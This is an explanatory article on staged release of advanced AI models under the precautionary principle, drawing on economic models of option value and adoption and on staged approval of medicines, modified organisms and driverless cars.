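# Staged release of advanced AI under precaution, and common safety requirements across countries

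## What precaution and staged release mean

Staged release means giving a new AI system to a few users first, and to more users only as evidence of its safety comes in. On 26 June 2026 the American developer OpenAI gave its new model GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, all with the US government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI opened the model to everyone thirteen days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

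The usual reason for releasing an AI system in stages is precaution, because nobody yet knows how much harm the system could do, and the harm might be hard to undo. Developers work in several countries and their users live in nearly every country, so a country that slows its own developers also has to consider what other countries will do.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. It began in German law in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, during the drafting of air pollution legislation, and spread to environmental treaties and European law (Bourguignon, *The precautionary principle*, 2015, a study for the European Parliament). Its supporters point to cases such as leaded petrol. Companies added lead to fuel from the 1920s to the 1990s, and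 scientists now associate high childhood exposure to lead with brain damage.

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, where "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective protection. A government can still decline to act because it judges that no measure is worth its cost.

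The strong form comes from a conference of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened at Wingspread in January 1998. The participants' statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The largest change is that whoever wants to carry on the activity, rather than the public, "should bear the burden of proof".

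Suppose a company wants to sell a new stain-proof coating for sofas, and a single animal study hints at liver damage. The weak form roughly requires the regulator not to dismiss the risk just because the study is inconclusive, to look for protection that is worth its cost, such as a warning label or a dose limit, and to be ready to justify that protection. The coating can go on sale in the meantime. Under the strong form, the regulator keeps the coating off the market until the company has shown that it is safe.

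Laws differ on who bears the burden of proof. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared American and European chemicals law in 2007. Under the American act of the time, the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to demonstrate that a chemical would cause unreasonable risk, whereas REACH, the European regulation, required companies to ensure that their chemicals did no harm. But even in the European Union, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal portal, consumers must in most cases show that a product on the market is dangerous. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives.

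Defenders of the burden of proof ask for proof up to a set threshold, not certainty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes clear. A rule of this kind is therefore incomplete until someone has settled who must prove what, and to what standard. Who bears the burden also affects how much people learn about a product's safety. A company that must show its product is safe before selling it has a reason to run studies, while a company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to investigate.

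Definitions of the precautionary principle range from weak to strong, and Rio and Wingspread are only two of them. *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty, which do not agree with one another. Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that critics call the weak ones trivial and the strong ones incoherent. But even the strictest reading does not by itself require a ban. Bourguignon notes that many authors agree on this, and that the European Commission wants precautionary measures to be proportionate and open to review as new data arrive. The Commission also wants it to be clear who must produce the data.

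The economist Alan Randall took this idea further, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by relating the strength of the evidence, the seriousness of the threat and the potency of the remedy. For Randall, a good remedy protects people and also produces evidence about the threat. The more likely it is to produce such evidence, the less evidence a regulator should need before using it. Releasing a product to a small group and watching what happens is such a remedy, so staged release fits both the weak and strong forms of precaution. It is a fairly cheap measure that a regulator can take without proof of harm, as the weak form allows, and it lets the developer collect the proof of safety that the strong form requires.

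### The parts of a staged release

In AI, the term "staged release" goes back to GPT-2, an OpenAI model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions. The largest followed nine months later (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). In between, OpenAI used what it learned from the smaller versions to make decisions about the larger ones, and hoped the public would become warier of what it read. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by model size but GPT-5.6 by number of customers, which is the approach that matters most for current systems.

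"Staged" release can also mean something looser. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes it as release in stages or gradually "over a predetermined amount of time", with the intervals used for monitoring and research. Such a timetable could continue regardless of what the monitoring found. The European Union's directive on genetically modified organisms is stricter. It allows containment to be reduced and scale increased step by step, "but only if evaluation of the earlier steps" indicates that the next one can follow. In the full sense, staged release means widening access in steps, with each step depending on the results of the previous one.

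Staged release differs from a ban, a pause and a one-time licence. A ban closes access with no later step planned. A pause stops everyone for a while. Researchers can keep testing in the laboratory, but nobody learns from new use. A one-time licence is based on evidence, but all of it has to be in before the first sale, and the holder can then sell as widely as the licence allows.

A rollout in batches to protect the servers is the practice that looks most like staged release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes one of each. The company limited the GPT-5.6 preview partly because, in its view, tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. It also limited access to a very fast version, which runs on Cerebras hardware, "as we expand capacity". The difference is whether a bad safety finding would stop the next batch of users from getting access.

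A full staged release has four parts, beginning with release to a limited group. This group often consists of trusted partners, meaning organisations vetted to receive the model before general release. Partners who owe their access to the developer may hesitate to publish unflattering results, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose them. Such a board might also pick a wider range of users than the developer would, and so uncover more ways of using the model.

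The developer also needs to decide what it wants to learn from the stage, because otherwise the first group is just a set of early customers. OpenAI wanted to learn from its preview whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their ordinary work.

A gate is the decision point between two stages. It needs a statement of the evidence required and a person or body with the authority to decide. These tend to be unclear in real cases. When GPT-5.6 went from preview to general release, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had approved the release, but a White House official responded that no such permission was necessary.

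The last part is rollback, the power to narrow or withdraw access after release. Without it, expanded access can't be undone, so the people who approve each expansion have to be right the first time. Whether a developer has this power depends mostly on where the model's weights are.

### Weights, access and compute

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

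Most leading developers keep their models' weights on machines they control and sell access through a service. Users type into a web page or an app, or a customer's software sends requests over an application programming interface (API). In both cases the company can see what users send and can cut them off. Solaiman notes that API access also lets a developer track risky behaviour and limit how fast anyone sends requests. For these services, general release means that any customer can use the service.

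With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The hardware for large models is expensive, which excludes some people. Open weights greatly help outside researchers, who can study the model directly. But users can also remove safety controls such as content filters, and the developer can never roll back the release because it can't recall the copies. A leak can also make rollback impossible before the developer intends to publish the weights. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

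The first stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses its own model, for instance to write code, before anyone outside has access. A plan that counts its stages from the first outside customer leaves this one out.

The debate about staged release is mainly about frontier models: general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. This definition is precautionary. The paper uses "could" because many of the safeguards it proposes have to start before anyone knows whether a given model has such abilities.

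It also means regulators need some sign to go by before test results are available. The usual candidate is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps more than any model had needed by 2023, as a first marker that they expected regulators to refine over time. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers run thousands of chips at once. Compute is useful as a marker because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since better data or a cleverer method can produce an equally able model with less of it.

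### Why borders matter

A model that one country holds back can still be released in another, or developers elsewhere can build something like it. During the first staged release in AI, while OpenAI was withholding the largest GPT-2 model, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University in the United States independently replicated it. The Munich student decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but the Brown group published, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work for GPT-2, since motivated people could reproduce it anyway.

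Students could not replicate a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the GPT-2 example overstates how easily today's frontier models spread. But rival companies with large budgets can, and a thief who steals the weights doesn't need to train a model at all. Anderljung and colleagues list rapid proliferation as one of three core problems in regulating such models. If a comparable model appears abroad after six months without any safeguards, a careful release at home protects against that kind of misuse for at most six months.

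One country's decision can also restrict users in other countries. Axios reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two models made by the American developer Anthropic, which in effect took both models off the market.

The Rio Declaration addresses the same problem with polluting industries. Under Principle 14, states should cooperate to prevent the transfer of seriously harmful activities and substances to other states. Under Principle 12, measures against cross-border environmental problems should rest on international consensus as far as possible. But the declaration also recognizes, in Principle 11, that one country's standards may be wrong for another and cost it too much, especially if it is poor.

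Countries can reconcile their safety requirements in three main ways. Under harmonisation, they adopt the same requirement, such as the same limit on bacteria per gram of beef. Under mutual recognition, they accept each other's tests or approvals, so beef certified by a laboratory in the exporting country doesn't need a second test at the border. Under equivalence, their requirements differ, but the importing country accepts the exporter's because they protect people equally well. For example, a country that requires slaughterhouses to rinse carcasses with hot water may accept beef from one that requires a mild acid instead. For AI, harmonisation would mean a shared list of tests, mutual recognition would mean that governments accept each other's test reports, and equivalence would mean that a government accepts foreign safeguards it judges to be as good as its own.

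Any of these is hard to reach when countries disagree about how much caution is enough, as the dispute over beef also shows. European authorities banned imports of meat from animals treated with growth hormones, and the dispute went to the World Trade Organization. According to Bourguignon, its Appellate Body held in 1998 that members may choose their own level of protection, even one more cautious than international standards imply. But under the relevant trade agreement, a country that provisionally restricts imports on insufficient evidence must keep looking for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

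## When releasing in steps is worth the delay

Restricting imports while a country looks for better evidence has costs, such as higher beef prices. A developer that holds back a model loses sales, and its customers go without any benefits the model would have brought them. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when such delays are worthwhile, first for the development of wild land and more recently for AI.

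### Option value

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland worth 100. If it leaves the forest standing, there is a 40% chance that the plants contain a valuable medicine, which would make the forest worth 200, and a 60% chance that the forest is worth only 20. The standing forest is worth 92 on average, so a government that has to make a final choice today clears it.

Suppose a year of research would show which kind of forest it is. The government could then keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, for an average value of 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140. That is 40 more than clearing the forest today, so the government should wait if the lost year of farming is worth less than 40.

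This 40 is the option value of keeping the choice open. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later put it in its simplest form:

option value = E[max] − max[E]

Here E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true, and max means choosing the best action. E[max] is the average result of learning first and then choosing, and max[E] is the average result of choosing before learning. The difference is never negative, because someone who has learned something can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about averages.

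But waiting has option value only if the decision is irreversible. If the government could restore the forest at no cost, it would lose nothing by clearing it now. The research also has to resolve some of the uncertainty, or the government gives up a harvest for nothing. The forest example comes from *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, though the numbers here are different. The chapter points out that waiting can also do irreversible damage, which matters for AI. A government that puts off climate policy until the science improves lets the planet warm in the meantime.

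Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse. A developer can more easily withdraw a hosted model, but can't undo what users have already done with it.

### When better science is a reason to hold back

The decision about the forest is yes or no, but many harms build up with use, such as those from asbestos or carbon dioxide. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether people should use less of such a substance now because they expect scientists to know more later. In their model, people consume a good that may be toxic over two periods, and the damage in the second period depends on their total consumption. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the good is.

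The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on current consumption. The information will help people adjust later, so they can expect to be better off and worry less about consuming now. But they will also react more strongly to the news, which makes their future exposure harder to predict, and a prudent person prepares for that by consuming less today.

Which effect wins depends on people's preferences. Let v be the satisfaction, or utility, that people get from consumption in the second period. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if

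P ≥ 2A,

so prudence must be at least twice as large as risk aversion.

This condition is demanding. Economists often assume that people have constant relative risk aversion, meaning that they feel the same about a gamble over a given share of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. If relative risk aversion is γ and consumption is c, then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is 1 or less. Someone with a γ of 1 is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. For anyone who would refuse that gamble, better science in the future is a reason to consume more now. According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

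Even P ≥ 2A is sufficient only for a family of utility functions that includes those with constant γ, for small risks, or for harms that can take just two values. Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. Gollier and colleagues added the constraint that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In their simulation with γ at 0.5, better information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4 without this constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, the effects of information and irreversibility opposed each other, so the best level of early consumption could rise or fall.

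Expecting to know more next year is a weak reason to hold back an AI system if its harms are gradual and a developer can stop them later, but a much better reason if they are irreversible.

### Models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology, such as generative AI, that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, every industry that has switched suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best plan is therefore to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

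In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and half of the industries can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement delays adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when the eventual benefits are very large, a short delay loses only a small part of them. In industries where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

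The gradual path depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger just by waiting, no matter how few industries use the technology. Its length depends heavily on how fast they learn. If a disaster took one year on average to arrive instead of 20, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would give full adoption after about seven years.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that harms show up only through use, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 5. A planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, and values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Full adoption in the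 first period loses 0.5 on average, but it shows for certain whether AI is harmful. The 70% chance that it isn't, and that the second period therefore brings a benefit of 1, is worth 0.63 today. Adopting at once therefore gives an average net gain of 0.13.

That works because the planner can withdraw AI after a bad first period. Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, learning makes optimists more cautious and pessimists less so. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere may hold some of it back, while a pessimist who would otherwise have adopted none may adopt a little to learn.

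In Gans' model, when adoption is reversible, the best choice is to adopt AI fully or not at all. Learning rises in proportion to use, so a first period with 10% adoption and no observed harm would lower the planner's estimate of the risk only from 30% to about 28%. A small pilot would be worthwhile only if the first users revealed more about the risk than later users.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles built that assumption into their model. In one version, a test on 1% of the users needed for a conclusive answer has a 10% chance of giving one. Their conclusion about how to regulate AI has changed. Their 2023 paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that mandatory testing combined with liability for harm came close to the best possible outcome if tests were cheap.

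The newer version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replaces liability with two decisions by a regulator. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. Based on the results, it then approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, liability works well when developers and regulators agree about the risks. But a developer who is sure that its system is harmless expects never to pay, so liability doesn't slow it down. To set a tax based on expected harm correctly, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

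This result assumes that the regulator can reverse the first release. If it can't, the test has no use in the model, and the regulator either allows or forbids the system. Guerreiro and colleagues also measure success by the regulator's beliefs about risk, so the model can't show what happens when an overcautious regulator holds back a safe system. They accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its AI model Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, as a real case of limited testing. But a developer in their model ignores most of the harm to other people, so if left alone it tests on too many users. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue in *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* that competition makes voluntary restraint even less likely.

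*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both use and the passage of time. It assumes that nobody can reverse the spread of the technology, and that the company gains more than society does from a success or loses less from a failure. The best policy in the model is an adjustable speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. A company that privately learns something bad can still stay below the cap, which benefits everyone else. This matters because companies often know more than regulators and, as *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out, have little reason to report what they know truthfully when they disagree with regulators about how far to go.

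This kind of speed limit is staged release with many small gates. It gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows or wants, though a regulator who knew the company well might do better on average. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later, so companies have reason to believe it will last. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower growth gives researchers and lawmakers time to reduce the harm itself.

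### A worked example

A simpler example shows how informative a pilot has to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is harmful. Releasing it to everyone is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,500 if it is harmful. The expected value of release is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60, so if the only choices are full release and no release, the developer should not release it.

The developer could run a pilot first. The pilot costs 5 in delay if the model is safe and 30 in harm if it is not. It reveals a harmful model with probability d, in which case the developer withdraws the model. If the pilot is clean, the developer releases the model to everyone. The average value of this plan is

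0.9 × (100 − 5) − 0.1 × 30 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 1,500 = 150d − 67.5.

| Chance that the pilot reveals a harmful model (d) | Chance that the model is harmful after a clean pilot | Average value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | +82.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | +52.5 |
| 0.45 | 5.8% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8.2% | −37.5 |

A pilot that catches four out of five harmful models turns an average loss of 60 into a gain of 52.5. If it catches only one in five, going to full release after a clean pilot is worse than never releasing the model. Full release breaks even when the chance of harm is 6.25%, and a clean result from such a weak pilot still leaves the chance at 8.2%, so the developer should stop there.

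A pilot can also waste time when the risk is too small. With d at 0.8, immediate release is better if the initial chance of harm is below about 0.4%, because the loss from delay outweighs the harm the pilot prevents.

### What small pilots miss

The value of d depends on how many people take part in the pilot and what kind of harm the developer is looking for. Suppose a harmful model seriously harms one user in 10,000, at random, and the developer notices every case. A pilot with 2,200 users then has about a 20% chance of revealing at least one case. The developer would need about 6,000 users to reach 45%, and 16,000 to reach 80%.

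A pilot with no observed harm also puts an upper bound on how common the harm is likely to be. If harm occurs independently among users at rate r, the chance of seeing none among n users is (1 − r)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 3,000 users without harm, the bound is one in 1,000. A rate that high would still produce a million cases among a billion users.

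The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the bound is a good reason to expand gradually. If the developer goes from 3,000 users to 30,000, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 30 cases, and the developer would very probably notice the problem before expanding further. If it goes straight to a billion users, it may not notice until many thousands of people have been harmed.

The bound holds only if later users resemble those in the pilot and use the model in similar ways. Some harms appear only at scale. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but has broader effects on people's behaviour once it is widely used. Similarly, one investor following a chatbot's advice to sell has no effect on the market, but ten million following it on the same morning might cause a crash.

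Other harms develop too slowly to appear in a short pilot such as the thirteen-day preview of GPT-5.6. For example, people who rely on a model for years may lose skills they would otherwise have kept.

The bound is least useful against deliberate attackers. Developers vet their trusted partners partly to keep attackers out, so the absence of harm among 3,000 of these partners' users is almost no evidence about what a criminal would do with the model. A longer pilot with the same honest users would add very little. An attacker who does get in can behave well until general release, and a single attacker among a billion users may cause a disaster. Developers therefore have to look for this kind of harm directly, for instance by hiring experts to attack the model (red-teaming).

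### Objections to waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Releasing a new drug might harm patients, but so might keeping it off the market, so the principle forbids both. It also forbids both using nuclear power and giving it up, since the alternative may be burning more coal. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to guide decisions only because people notice some risks, usually the new and vivid ones, and overlook others. A regulator who demands proof that an AI model is safe, but no proof that delaying it is safe, therefore already favors delay.

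This is a good objection to any rule based only on the harms of acting. But the case for a pilot in the example above doesn't depend on such a rule. It is based on the harm from delay as well as the harm from release, and it supports immediate release when the risk is small enough. Sunstein also accepts a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes, which is where the case for staged release is strongest. However, the numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has good ones for a real frontier model. A regulator who has to guess can easily exaggerate a frightening harm and underestimate a dull one such as delay. Requiring regulators to write down how much harm they expect from each delay, as well as from release, would help.

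In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for a different default, in which innovators are free to try new things unless someone can show that serious harm is likely, and courts and regulators deal with problems as they arise. In the 1990s, American companies didn't need permission to build on the internet, and hardly anyone could have predicted which of their ideas would be useful. On this view, people learn a technology's uses and its faults by using it. A rule built around the worst case also prevents good outcomes, and nobody sees those losses because the products are never made.

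Some evidence suggests that legal risk discourages innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, adds that governments can use precaution to justify protectionism, and recommends rules for specific applications of AI rather than general rules.

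Thierer is probably right about most uses of AI. If an app gives bad recipes, the company can fix it the next day, and Gans' model shows why fast release is often best when users can go back. But dealing with problems as they arise only works if someone can still fix them. Nobody can recall published weights or bring back people killed in an attack, and a company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns. A pilot is also trial and error, but it exposes fewer people to the errors. Staged release doesn't require the same delay for every use, either. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting industries with little potential for harm adopt a technology freely while the most dangerous ones wait, which is close to what AEI wants.

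The evidence on implants is a fair warning, but it concerns liability, which a company may face years after a sale. A gate with a published standard and a deadline would leave a company less uncertain than liability does. If it had neither, it could be worse than liability, because the company wouldn't know what it had to show or how long it would have to wait.

The most serious objection is that some people need the model now. A patient whose disease is getting worse may not live until general release. A hospital's security team may be defending its network against attackers who already have a comparable model from another developer, and delay prolongs their advantage. These losses are as irreversible as the harms the pilot is meant to prevent, so option value doesn't automatically favour waiting.

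Whether a staged release is worth the delay depends on how large the losses are. In the worked example, delay loses 5 if the model is safe. With d at 0.8, this loss could rise to about 63, well over half of the benefit of full release, before the pilot became worse than never releasing the model. Even then, immediate release would lose 60 on average. So under these numbers, the people who wait have a strong claim to a faster and better pilot, but not to immediate release for everyone. If harm were less likely or less severe, they would also have a claim to immediate release.

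A developer can also reduce the harm from delay by choosing carefully who gets access first. Including hospitals and security teams among the trusted partners gives them a head start on attackers. But this only helps the organisations the developer thinks to include, which may leave out small clinics and volunteers who maintain widely used software. Once a stage has stopped producing information, the people still waiting gain nothing from the delay, so the developer should either expand access or find a better test.

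## How medicines, modified organisms and driverless cars are released in stages

Regulators of medicines, genetically modified organisms and driverless cars often decide whether they have learned enough from a small trial to justify a larger one. Some of their current rules exist because an earlier trial went badly wrong.

### Medicines

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application includes results from animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug, a plan for each trial and data from any earlier research on humans. The agency has 30 days to review the application. If the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk, or the application contains too little information about the risks, the FDA can impose a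 clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. Holds are rare, and the agency more often suggests improvements.

The company then tests the drug in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give it to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, over several months to find out how much of it the body can tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts from several months to two years. It produces more safety data and helps researchers design the phase 3 trials, but it is too small to show whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials test whether the drug works in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. They also provide most of the safety data, because rare or slow side effects are more likely to appear in a larger and longer trial.

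About 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. At these rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 make it through phase 3. Some of the others are dangerous, but many don't work well enough.

Even phase 3 trials can miss rare serious reactions. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the 3/n rule implies that the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 10,000 reactions among ten million later patients. Fewer than 3,000 participants actually take the drug, because some are in a control group. Monitoring therefore continues after approval. In phase 4, several thousand patients take part in further studies, which the FDA may require or the company may agree to, according to Texas Woman's University's *Clinical Trials Phases*.

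The FDA makes its two main decisions before the first human dose and before the drug goes on sale. In between, it is mostly the company that decides when to move to the next phase. The company must tell the FDA about new trial plans and serious side effects, and the FDA can still put trials on hold. After approval, the agency can require new warnings or withdraw the drug. Other countries' regulators make their own decisions, although they accept some of one another's work.

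The timing of doses matters even within phase 1. On 13 March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy young men TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, at intervals of about ten minutes. All six suffered a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many signalling molecules that they can damage organs. The men survived with intensive care, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a history of such antibodies.

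Animal tests had not revealed the danger. Scientists later pointed to differences between humans and monkeys in the molecule that the antibody targets. The researchers had set the first dose at a fraction of the amount they expected to be harmless. *TGN1412*, a review of the trial, calls this calculation "dangerously wrong" and says the monkeys' release of low levels of the same signalling molecules should have prompted more caution.

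An expert group led by Sir Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, which European regulators later adopted, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. The group wanted researchers to leave an appropriate interval between dosing volunteers and to consider starting with the lowest dose likely to have any measurable effect. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency published its first guideline on such trials. It recommended sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer in each group takes the drug first and researchers observe that person for an adequate period before giving it to anyone else. If the London researchers had waited a day after the first infusion, probably only one man would have fallen ill.

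The guideline didn't specify how many hours or days to wait. No single wait would suit every drug, since some reactions appear within minutes and others take days. In 2016 a healthy volunteer in Rennes, France, died in a trial of a different drug, and the agency then revised its guideline, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts. The new version covers when to stop a trial, how to review data as they arrive and when to move to the next dose, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017). A European phase 1 trial that follows this advice is a small staged release, in which one volunteer takes the drug, then the rest of the group does, and then another group takes a higher dose.

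### Modified organisms

Unlike a drug, a modified plant or insect can reproduce and cross borders. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* gives this as a reason for caution, since the effects of a release may be irreversible. Under its step-by-step principle, a modified organism moves from the laboratory or greenhouse to a field trial and then to the market, and containment is reduced only if the results of earlier steps allow it. Nobody can put a modified organism on the market without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect.

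While a modified organism is contained, it comes into contact mainly with the people who work with it. A field trial also exposes the surrounding wildlife and farms to it. Once the product is on the market, it may reach ecosystems and consumers anywhere in the EU.

To run a field trial, a company or research institute applies to the national authority with a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. Under the directive as adopted in 2001, the authority has 90 days to answer. Time spent waiting for information it has requested doesn't count, but it must give reasons for each request. The trial can't start without written consent, even if the authority misses the deadline. Afterwards, the applicant must report what the trial showed about risks to health and the environment.

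More people have a say before the product goes on the market. One national authority assesses the application, and the other member states and the European Commission then have 60 days to object. If they can't settle an objection among themselves, the decision moves to the EU level. Consent covers the whole EU but lasts at most ten years. To renew it, a company must submit its monitoring results, so the product is reviewed again after years of real use.

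If new evidence of risk appears during a field trial, the applicant must immediately take protective measures and inform the authority, which can suspend or end the trial. After a product has reached the market, a member state with new scientific grounds for concern can ban it on its own territory until the EU decides. Such bans became part of a trade dispute over modified crops. These powers prevent further planting or sale, but they don't retrieve organisms that have already spread. The directive's preamble states only that "means should be sought" for retrieving them.

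Gene drives make this problem much worse. Normally, a parent passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so the gene can spread through a wild population from a fairly small release. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The US National Academies in 2016 and the World Health Organization in 2021 both recommended testing such mosquitoes in phases, from the laboratory through small or confined trials to staged open releases and long-term surveillance. But the decision to leave confinement matters more than any later one, because even a small open release of a successful gene drive may spread beyond the release area.

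Target Malaria, an international research project that hopes to use gene drives eventually, began with mosquitoes without them. In July 2025 its team in Burkina Faso obtained permits from the national biosafety and environmental agencies. An ethics committee and the local villages also agreed, according to Target Malaria (2025). On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes, modified to have almost only male offspring, in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*).

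A week later the authorities told the team to suspend all its activities, and on 22 August the research ministry announced it had ended the project in the country. Officials sealed the project's facilities and planned to destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). A coalition of critics had strongly opposed the release. In its account, Target Malaria mentions no safety finding behind the decision, and one week left very little time to gather evidence for one.

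The mosquito project had every approval the law required, but the government still stopped it within eleven days. The mosquitoes had already been in the wild for a week when officials sealed the laboratory. Approval by technical agencies evidently didn't settle whether the country would accept the experiment.

### Driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, another for testing them without one, and a third for deployment, meaning operation outside a testing programme. A company must go through these stages in order. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, it must drive 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before these rules, the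 state did not allow heavy driverless trucks on its roads.

These distances are too short for a reliable estimate of the death rate. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher. All the companies with Californian permits together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

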